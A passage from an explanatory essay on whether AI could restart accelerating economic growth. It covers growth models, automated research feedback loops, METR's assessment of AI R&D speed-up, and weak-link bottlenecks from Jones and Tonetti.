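Yakovenko fitted a slower curve to the years before 1700. On this curve, growth still rises with population, but only from 0.036% a year with 4.5 million people to 0.09% with 580 million. The average exponent is about 0.2, well inside Garfinkel's range. If population had stayed on this curve, there would be about 0.8 billion people today.

The early curve crosses his later one in 1693, at 580 million people. The later curve gives growth of 0.39% a year there, more than four times the rate on the early curve. If growth depended only on population, the two rates couldn't differ this much, so something else must have changed, unless the early figures are badly wrong.

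Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. But the change seems too early for coal to have caused it, since Garfinkel says coal hardly mattered for growth before the nineteenth century. Crops from the Americas are a better candidate, at least for the start of the surge, because they spread through Europe and Asia after 1500.

Yakovenko relied on HYDE for the years before 1800, so the nearly exponential growth he found between 10,000 and 3000 BCE may partly reflect how gaps in the data were filled. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, reached the opposite conclusion, that population had never stagnated and so there was no escape from stagnation. Both conclusions are defensible because the early figures are so poor.

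### What the modern figures can support alone

The evidence that growth rose after 1700 doesn't depend on any of these guesses. World population growth rose from a few tenths of a per cent a year in the eighteenth century to 2% in the 1960s, and growth in income per person at the frontier rose from a very low rate to nearly 2% a year. The evidence that this rise ended, and that richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra people, is also modern.

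It is less certain that the loop between people and ideas drove growth for thousands of years before that. A weak acceleration before 1700 wouldn't refute it. Kremer's formula gives an exponent of about 0.2, the same as Yakovenko's early curve, if we use Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find and a land share of 0.27. But a loop that weak couldn't have produced the Industrial Revolution by itself, so some other change would have been needed.

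Roodman's exponent of 0.55 and his median date of 2047 are estimated from all twelve thousand years of data. The argument that slowdowns are temporary because earlier ones ended also uses the full record. Without the ancient data, the rise since 1700 is a single event, and either a hyperbola or a one-off transition can describe it. Yakovenko's hyperbola, fitted only to data since 1700, reaches infinity in 2030, so treating that single rise as a lasting trend can be enough to produce a date in this century.

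A one-off transition fits the frontier fairly well, since growth there rose during the nineteenth century and levelled off around 1900, as industry was taking over from farming. It explains less well why world population growth peaked six decades later and then fell. The demographic transition is still needed to explain that, whether or not growth had followed a smooth curve before.

Garfinkel thought that someone who believed growth had jumped twice, with farming and with industry, should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. The expected timing depends on whether one counts years or doublings of output. Two jumps in 12,000 years suggest a chance of 1% to 2% per century if every year is equally likely. Christiano thought it made more sense to count doublings. By Roodman's figures, output has doubled between seven and eight times since 1700, roughly as often as in Hanson's whole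 farming era, so by that measure another jump could come soon.

Davidson describes a more cautious argument that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. Growth has increased greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands, so it would be rash to rule out another increase. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* adds that many growth models predict acceleration whenever extra output can buy more of every input, including new ideas. That prediction comes from theory, so better data on ancient growth could make it more or less convincing but couldn't overturn it.

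## How AI could close the loop again

The old loop broke when extra output stopped leading to extra people, but part of that output is still invested in machines. If machines could do everything that people do at work, including research, extra output could again increase the supply of labour. More ideas would raise output, more output would pay for more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas.

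Davidson argues that, by default, we should expect the new loop to make growth accelerate because the old one did. The new loop could also run faster, since a person takes about twenty years to grow up and a company can copy a trained AI model almost immediately. But the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI adds researchers. The outcome depends on how steeply that difficulty rises and how much of the work AI takes over.

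### Automated research in an economy that still needs workers

Suppose that AI does all the research, but production still needs people. Output is then

Y = A × K^κ

where A is technology, K is capital and κ is capital's share in production, about a third today. The number of workers is constant, so the equation leaves it out. If people invest a steady share of output, capital eventually grows in proportion to output. Replacing K with Y and solving gives

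Y = A^(1/(1−κ))

With κ at one third, the exponent is 1.5, so a 1% improvement in technology raises output by about 1.5%. The extra half a percent or so comes from the additional machines that a richer economy builds.

AI researchers run on computers, which output can buy, so research effort R grows in proportion to output too. Putting this into the ideas production function, dA/dt = δR^λA^φ, and dividing by A gives

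growth rate of A = δ × A^(λ/(1−κ) + φ − 1)

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, or in other words if

λ/(1−κ) + φ > 1

Bloom and colleagues estimated 1−φ at 3.1 for the whole American economy, assuming that λ is 1. After a 1% improvement in technology, the economy needs 3.1% more research to keep technology growing at the same rate, but the improvement pays for only 1.5% more, so growth slows. Growth would accelerate only if capital's share were above about 0.68. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives the same threshold from the same estimate.

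That threshold may be too low. Erdil and Besiroglu apply the estimate to A as defined here. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, apply it to Jones's measure of technology, which includes the extra capital that better technology leads to. A 1% rise in A is a 1.5% rise in Jones's measure. If the estimate applies to Jones's measure, 1−φ in the equations here rises from 3.1 to 4.65, and the threshold for capital's share rises to 0.78.

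The same equations give the growth exponent B for output:

B = λ − (1−κ)(1−φ)

This is Kremer's formula for the farming era, with 1−κ in place of land's share, θ. Both terms are the share of inputs that don't grow when output does. In Kremer's model, land was the only such input, with a share of perhaps a tenth to a third. After the demographic transition, labour also stopped growing with output, and the share rose to about two thirds. AI would lower it again by taking over more of the work.

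| Capital's share κ | B if 1−φ is 3.1 | B if 1−φ is 4.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (today) | −1.07 | −2.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.55 | −1.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

With today's capital share, automating research falls well short of the condition on either measure, but the shortfall may be smaller than it looks. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that the average researcher has become less able as a larger share of people has gone into research. If so, growth in the number of researchers overstates growth in research effort. Ekerdt and Wu estimate λ/(1−φ) at about 0.6 instead of a third, which would lower the threshold for capital's share to between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the measure of technology. AI companies could avoid the decline in average ability by running many copies of their best model.

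Automating research could also cause a long surge without meeting the condition. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many researchers as the world has now. The total computing power of Nvidia chips has been doubling every ten months, and ten more years at that pace would multiply it by about 4,000. With λ/(1−φ) at a third, 4,000 times as much research would eventually make technology 16 times as advanced. At the 1% a year that new ideas have recently added to American incomes, the same progress would take about 280 years.

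Chip purchases can't outgrow the economy forever, but they have room to grow, because spending on computers and other information equipment is less than 2% of American output. Once the surge ended, growth would again depend on population growth, and more strongly than before. Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research would raise steady growth in income per person from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

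All this assumes that a shortage of researchers limits growth, but in some rival models other things do. In some, experiments have to be done one after another, so extra researchers soon add very little. In others, each invention destroys the profits from an earlier one, so firms invest less in research when inventions arrive too quickly. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) described a case in which partly automating research slows growth. In their model, inventing something takes two stages, and AI speeds up only one. That shortens the monopoly that rewards firms for the other stage, so they invest less in that stage.

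### Better software on the same chips

AI research might also speed itself up without any help from the wider economy. Suppose that AI does all the work of improving AI software, and that the number of chips never changes. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to A, which now stands for the efficiency of AI software, and

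growth rate of A = δ × A^(λ + φ − 1)

Progress accelerates if λ/(1−φ) is above 1. The estimate for the whole economy is only about a third, but software has its own values of λ and φ.

The steady-growth formula implies that λ/(1−φ) equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of both. In its main calculation, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year while research effort triples, so the ratio is exactly 1, which is the threshold. Other estimates have the computing power falling 3.5-fold or 10-fold a year, which would put the ratio at 1.1 or 2.1.

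Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a similar conclusion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They found that software efficiency has probably grown faster than the research effort behind it. If so, the first systems that fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months, even with fixed computing power. Forethought is less sure in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%.

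These estimates are probably too optimistic about what AI could do with a fixed supply of chips, because they come from years when computing power was growing fast. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work. If researchers and computing power for experiments each account for half of research effort, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips would raise effort by only 41%, and λ/(1−φ) would have to be above 2.

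Some software gains also depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which the efficiency of early training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If companies couldn't train ever larger models, they might lose part of that progress. Other gains have a ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a million AI researchers working side by side may not achieve much more than a smaller number if each step has to wait for the previous one.

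So the software loop might accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. A spurt could still matter a great deal for the economy if it lasted long enough to produce AI that can do most other jobs.

### Automating production as well

If AI and robots also do the work in production, capital's share κ approaches 1. If κ is exactly 1, growth accelerates no matter how steeply ideas get harder to find, as long as research still makes some progress.

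Land and other natural resources keep κ slightly below 1. Trammell and Korinek put the share of these resources at under 5%, so κ could rise to about 0.95. A 1% improvement in technology would then raise output, and the research it funds, by about 20%, far more than the 3.1% or 4.65% needed to keep technology growing at the same rate. According to the table, B would be about 0.8, so an economy twice as large would grow 70% to 80% faster.

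Growth would jump even if technology kept improving at a constant pace, because the economy could build its own workforce. If technology grows by 1% a year, output grows by 1.5% a year when κ is a third and by 20% when κ is 0.95.

Erdil and Besiroglu went further and assumed no technological progress. At the hardware prices they used, computing power equal to a human brain's costs about $15,000. If an AI worker cost that much and did the work of an average American, output would grow by more than 30% a year as long as people invested at least a fifth of it. Western countries have often saved that much. The estimate of the brain's computing power is the weakest number, because nobody knows how much computing power it takes to match a person at work.

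Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries without this result. Aghion, Jones and Jones explain why in a model where production consists of many tasks. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth stays steady, because the tasks people still do limit total output. Growth accelerates only if automation speeds up enough or machines take over every task.

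Physical work is much further from that point than office work. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, use an estimate of about 10,000 humanoid robots in the world in 2025, all made in ordinary factories. Their condition for a self-sustaining robot population is that robots must build new robots faster than the old ones wear out. They had no production data to test this condition because robots don't yet build robots in any meaningful way.

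Almeida and colleagues are more sceptical. They simulated three ways in which AI might help human researchers, and found that growth would explode only with unlikely combinations of parameters. This is evidence that AI tools for human researchers are not enough to make growth explode. But they left out AI that could replace people altogether, which in early 2024 they still regarded as science fiction, so their result doesn't apply to an economy in which AI does both the research and the production.

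### Loops that reinforce one another

AI is unlikely to automate research, chip making and the rest of the economy one at a time. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth alone can do so together.

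A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose that AI does all research, both on software and on everything else, but that production still needs people. The number of AI researchers depends on how many chips output can buy and on how efficiently the software uses them. Now follow what happens when research effort rises by 1%:

- Better technology eventually raises output by λ/(1−φ) × 1/(1−κ) per cent. With the estimates for the whole economy, that is 0.32 × 1.5, or about 0.5%, and the extra output buys 0.5% more chips.
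- Better software lets each chip run more researchers. Call this gain r per cent, where r is λ/(1−φ) for software.

Growth accelerates if the two gains add up to more than the original 1%. This requires r to be above 0.5, or 0.7 if the estimate for the whole economy uses Jones's measure of technology, compared with 1 when chips were fixed. Most of the estimates for software are fairly comfortably above these thresholds, though the need for experiments could still lower r.

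Better chips would also help. For chips, 1−φ is only 0.2, so λ/(1−φ) is about 5, though Trammell and Korinek note that this assumes chip makers didn't benefit from progress elsewhere. Forethought gives the loop through chip design a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, and the loop through building more chips an 80% chance. Both loops are slower than the software loop because they need new factories.

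Davidson and colleagues also simulated their full model, using recent trends in AI progress. When AI fully automated software research and just 5% of research in other fields, the model reached a singularity within six years. As with Roodman's curve, some limit would have to slow growth before then. The more useful finding is that AI doesn't have to take over all of science before the loops begin to reinforce one another, at least if the trends used to calibrate the model hold.

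### Davidson's odds and other forecasts

In a 2021 report, Davidson asked whether gross world product could grow by more than 30% a year by 2100, a rate he called explosive growth. Besides the loop between ideas and AI, he pointed to models that economists designed to explain the steady growth of the past century. Most of these models also predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour.

He thought explosive growth was plausible but far from certain. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), he put the chance that human-level AI would arrive in time at more than 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he gave explosive growth a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrived. Multiplying the two gives roughly 10%. He also considered stagnation highly plausible, because population growth is slowing and ideas are getting harder to find.

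The first of these probabilities is now the most out of date. In a 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Korinek cite the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, that AI would match people at any intellectual task by 2033. If such AI is nearly certain to arrive this century, Davidson's estimate of the chance of explosive growth would be closer to 30% than to 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

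Most economists have not expected growth to accelerate again. In the survey that Davidson found most relevant, the experts' average forecast for growth in world income per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year. Every expert thought there was at least a 90% chance that growth would average less than 5%. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and didn't mention AI, and they rated their own expertise in the subject at 6 out of 10.

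Erdil and Besiroglu trust the semi-endogenous theory partly because it explains both the acceleration before the demographic transition and the steady growth afterwards. This is only limited support, since economists knew both facts when they developed the theory. A better test is whether AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it.

### AI research in 2026

The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's research between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions.

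METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Their main measure was a single score that combines a model's results on many tests. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

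The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Perhaps Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or perhaps Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do. Either way, one company's doubling may overstate the industry's acceleration.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but was very uncertain about this estimate. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training could not account for the speed-up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further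 acceleration over the next year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the assessment as a sign that AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year if the trend continues. That is possible, but the model by Cunningham and colleagues shows that a loop too weak to sustain itself could also double the pace.

Cunningham and colleagues measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A one-point gain on the index takes about a 15% improvement in software efficiency. Software efficiency and research effort have grown equally fast, so the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. The researchers estimated the actual gain at about 9%, based on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them.

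The loop is therefore about 60% as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself. A 10% gain in efficiency leads to a further 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of 25%. Over time, AI would improve about two and a half times as fast as without the loop, if human effort and computing power kept growing at their old rates. If they stopped growing, progress would slow again. A loop of this strength could produce roughly METR's doubling.

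The 9% is a rough figure, and it is probably rising. In a survey by METR, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for one of its 2026 models. People are not very good at judging their own productivity. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so the companies are at least acting as if the tools work. If the gain per point rose from 9% to 15%, the loop would pass the threshold without any new kind of AI.

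### Faster AI, ordinary growth

None of this shows up yet in economic growth. Trammell and Korinek used tests that Nordhaus devised to look for early signs of an AI-driven acceleration, and found none in data up to 2025. Growth wasn't rising, and computers' share of investment wasn't growing rapidly. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by just 1.4% over the next three years.

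One reason is that the loop through AI research doesn't depend on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making a program run faster, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. AI companies can check immediately whether a program runs faster, so their models learn such tasks quickly. It takes much longer to find out whether a model ran a warehouse well or gave a client good advice, and there is less data to learn from. So AI could keep getting better at improving AI while its usefulness elsewhere grew at an ordinary pace.

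The other loop, from AI to output and back to AI, has hardly started. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still pay for most of their spending because they expect larger profits later. Spending on AI therefore depends mostly on expected output, rather than on actual output as in the growth models. Investors' funding can keep research growing for years, but it would end quickly if they changed their minds.

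AI is also still a small part of the economy. A sector that makes up 2% of output and grows by 50% a year adds only one percentage point to total growth, which is easy to miss among the effects of recessions, wars and changes in energy prices.

Trammell and Korinek point out that weak growth now doesn't rule out a sudden change later. If AI automates research first and the rest of the economy only afterward, output figures would give almost no warning. That is fair, but it also lets supporters of the theory explain away any number of ordinary years. A rise in capital's share of income would be harder to dismiss. As long as people still do part of the work, that share would have to rise from about a third to at least two thirds before output began to accelerate by itself, unless the software loop made up the difference. The share has risen only modestly so far, and Trammell and Korinek think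 other causes easily account for the increases.

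## What the other explanations imply for AI-driven growth

If growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer led to extra people, AI could restart the acceleration by doing the work those people would have done. The other explanations are less encouraging, because even if AI made thinking abundant, the world might still lack great inventions, energy or permission to build.

| Explanation | Would AI remove the cause? | What would favour this explanation |
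|---|---|---|
| Output stopped leading to more people | Yes, if AI can do research and most other work | Growth rises with the number of AI workers while human population stays flat |
| The great inventions ran out | Perhaps not, because more researchers may find little | Research effort multiplies, but productivity growth doesn't rise even in fields that AI has automated |
| Energy became expensive or stopped growing | Only if AI leads to much more cheap energy | Growth stays flat while AI improves, then rises when energy gets cheaper |
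| Regulation | No, though large gains would give governments a reason to change the rules | Countries with the same AI but looser rules grow much faster |
| Spending moved to slow-improving services | Only as far as AI can provide those services | Automated work takes a shrinking share of spending, and pay rises for work AI can't do |
| Statistics miss output | There is no real slowdown to remove | Health, leisure and daily life improve quickly while measured output doesn't |

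AI could also remove one of these limits and then run into another.

### Inventions, energy and rules

If the twentieth century used up the great inventions, AI would add researchers to a search with little left to find. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad similarly compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Thorstad argues that the shrinking supply of easy discoveries causes this problem, rather than the researchers, so AI researchers would face it too.

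They probably would, but the models of AI-driven growth already allow for it. Gordon's theory is a bigger problem for these models, because AI can't repeat one-off changes such as the move from farms to cities, though it might bring others of similar size. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that AI research could give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, which might matter more to them than faster economic growth.

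World output is still far below its ultimate physical limits. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that towns and buildings cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Output could therefore grow roughly a hundredfold before land ran out, even if each unit of output needed as much land and energy as it does now. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 18 years. These limits would therefore allow explosive growth to start, but would end it fairly soon afterwards.

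The speed of construction would limit growth sooner. For output to grow by 30% a year, the stock of power stations, factories and machines has to grow at a similar rate, unless they become much more productive. The best precedent is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its fastest years. Erdil and Besiroglu think that doubling the 15% rate is feasible if AI helps with construction.

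They also made a rougher estimate. Growth had sped up about thirtyfold since the farming era before slower population growth stopped the acceleration. A simple statistical rule applied to this single case gives a 40% chance that some new bottleneck would appear before growth sped up another tenfold. They settled on a substantially lower figure, but one past bottleneck is very weak evidence for either a high or a low estimate.

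Rules are a different kind of obstacle, because better AI can't abolish them. Governments could restrict the training of large AI models, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or stop companies from training AI on copyrighted work. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold back growth for decades. They argue that countries that relaxed them would gain enormous wealth and perhaps military power, and that better software would make AI cheaper to train and harder to police. They also note that England tried to keep its industrial machines and skilled workers from leaving between the 1780s and 1840s, but smugglers defeated the ban.

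England, however, wanted to keep the technology to itself, not to restrict its use at home. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, since many governments limited it despite its economic value. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI rules to work more like nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. That may be right for rules on AI models, but it is less convincing for the planning rules that govern power lines, mines and factories, which could slow an AI-driven boom even if they don't target AI.

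### How slow tasks limit the whole economy

Unlike factory machines, AI can provide many services itself, such as translation and tutoring. But an economy also needs services that AI can't yet provide, and these could hold back the rest. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Economists call such tasks weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring had stiffened in the cold. Better engines or computers could not have made up for that seal. Kremer, who also tested the loop between people and ideas, built an economic model around this example.

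How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity between software and all other inputs is 0.5, a 1% fall in software's relative price leads firms to use only about 0.5% more software relative to other inputs. The price falls by more than use rises, so software's share of spending shrinks.

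With an elasticity below 1, even an infinite amount of one input can't make total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. Call the amount of software S, everything else X, and total output Y, and let all three start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5,

1/Y = 0.02/S + 0.98/X

Now let AI produce unlimited free software. As S goes to infinity, 0.02/S goes to zero, which leaves

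Y = X/0.98

Infinite software raises output by only 2%, from 1 to 1.02, because people still need everything else. If the elasticity were exactly 1, the equation would be Y = S^0.02 × X^0.98, and infinite software would make output infinite.

For any elasticity ε below 1, making some tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by

(1/(1 − share))^(ε/(1−ε))

where the share is what those tasks cost as a fraction of GDP. The table applies this formula to larger parts of the economy.

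| Tasks with infinite output | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid work (a third of GDP) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of GDP | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of GDP | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti assume that roughly half of all paid work could be done remotely by a person with a computer. If AI could do unlimited amounts of this work, output would rise by just under a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. In a later essay, Jones assumed that this work accounts for half of all inputs and again got a gain of 19%, which matches an elasticity of 0.2. Spread over twenty years, that gain would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, which is large by ordinary standards but far below explosive growth.

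These figures assume that the people AI replaces do nothing afterwards, because the formula holds every other input fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu instead assume that all the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − share). For half of all paid work, with an elasticity of 0.3, this raises the gain from 19% to 78%. Spread over twenty years, a 78% gain would add almost 3 percentage points a year to growth. The true gain is probably between the two figures, since an accountant, for example, can't immediately become an electrician.

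The gains get much larger as fewer tasks remain for people. If people still do a tenth of the tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, Erdil and Besiroglu's method gives a hundredfold increase in output. Growth would be nearly 60% a year if this took a decade, but 12% a year if it took forty years. With an elasticity of 0.3, the increase in output is 27-fold.

### What the elasticity might be

Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly. Most studies measure the elasticity between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review with an average estimate of about 0.3 and newer studies with estimates from 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms hand some workers' tasks to machines, so capital can replace labour more easily than one task can replace another. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from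 a different review and apply it to tasks without that adjustment.

A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, computers should be earning a growing share of the economy's income. Their share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%.

That is good evidence that the elasticity is below 1, at least for computers so far. It doesn't show whether it is 0.3 or 0.75, and the bottom row of the table shows how much the difference matters.

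### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much past growth came from automation. Their latest full draft, from March 2026, carries the warning "Preliminary — the numbers may change".

In their model, production requires a fixed set of essential tasks, each done by a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". Across American private business, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took on an average of 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

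They also had to assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. This is plausible because tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines.

A firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving quickly and the worker doesn't. Jones and Tonetti express growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output obtained from given amounts of labour and capital, as

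growth of TFP = baseline + capital's share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that affects all tasks equally. For 1950–2023, the estimates are roughly

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and this accounts for practically all productivity growth.

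Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. The automated tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero. At least 87% of the productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared. In their account, growth depended on constantly giving machines new tasks as well as improving the machines.

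With an elasticity of 0.1, the figure falls from 87% to 57%. The result is even more sensitive to ChatGPT's estimates of how fast firms automated tasks. If the true pace was only half what ChatGPT estimated, machines' lead over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The method's lower bound on the share of productivity growth that depended on new automation would then be less than 5%, though the true share could still be much higher.

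### Two simulated futures

In their model of future growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that machines take over research as well as production. New ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They also assume that ideas get harder to find, as steeply as Bloom and colleagues estimated.

In the slow simulation, machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth.

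In their fast simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, which have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. In slides that Jones presented in May 2026, the fast simulation reaches 13% growth in 2040, while the slow simulation barely changed.

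The fast simulation takes decades to reach infinity because a few human tasks limit output until machines take them over. It also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate, so it assumes a speedup that hasn't happened yet.

If people must always do some essential tasks, neither simulation ends in an explosion. Growth rises for a while and then falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In the slow simulation, the paths with complete and incomplete automation look almost identical for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell before then which path the economy was on.

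The slow simulation is also closer to an explosion than its growth figures suggest. In this model, growth eventually explodes if the following ratio is above 1:

(improvement of people + automation rate/(1−ε)) / growth of output

Jones and Tonetti's values give (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 0.98. An automation rate of 1.8% a year instead of 1.7% would push the ratio past 1. The difference would hardly be noticeable this century, but it means weak links in this model mainly delay an explosion, and prevent it only if some essential tasks can never be automated.

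### Replies to the weak-link argument

The blog Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because automation may come much sooner than in either simulation. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI that can learn many kinds of work had much effect on the economy. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and looking after a confused dementia patient at night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. Once machines can do all such tasks, the elasticity between human and machine work no longer matters, and energy becomes the more likely limit on growth.

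The date of 2030 looks too early. It depends on robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person, and humanoid robots of any kind are still rare. Even if the software were ready, companies would still have to build the factories. But the argument would still work if good general-purpose robots arrived in the 2040s. That is much sooner than in the slow simulation, where people go on doing some essential tasks well into the next century.

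Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in the model, each new idea improves machines at every task at once. Real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are highest. Radiologists are an example. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the many parts of the job besides reading scans, but radiologists' high pay is also a strong incentive to automate those parts.

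This objection has some force, but inventors sought profits before AI too, so the historical automation rate of 1.7% a year already reflects their efforts to replace expensive workers. Coey's argument therefore works only if AI makes it easier, not just more profitable, to aim research at a particular bottleneck.

The numbers estimated from the past may also stop applying. Coey suggests that AI could help scientists find and combine earlier discoveries, which would raise φ, the effect of existing technology on finding more. It could also help them choose better experiments, which would raise λ, the effect of extra research effort. AI that works like a digital employee would increase the supply of labour directly, whereas the model treats AI as better capital. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than modelling them.

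New kinds of production might also avoid old tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat each invention as a new way of doing a task that people have always done. Farmers tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. But some inventions make a task unnecessary. Watching a film at home no longer requires anyone to run a rental shop, and a building designed with replaceable wiring panels might never need an electrician to open its walls. AI could therefore remove some weak links without learning to do the tasks involved. Jones and Tonetti considered adding new products to their model and expected many of the same results, but left this for later work.

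This way around weak links won't work where people want a person to do the work, as many do in sport and child care. Baumol's argument about slow-improving services would still apply there.

Other models allow faster growth even with weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models a network of research fields in which growth can reach a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation does the same. So most of this dispute is about how quickly machines will take over the last essential tasks, which past data on automation can't settle.

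### Doubts about AI progress itself

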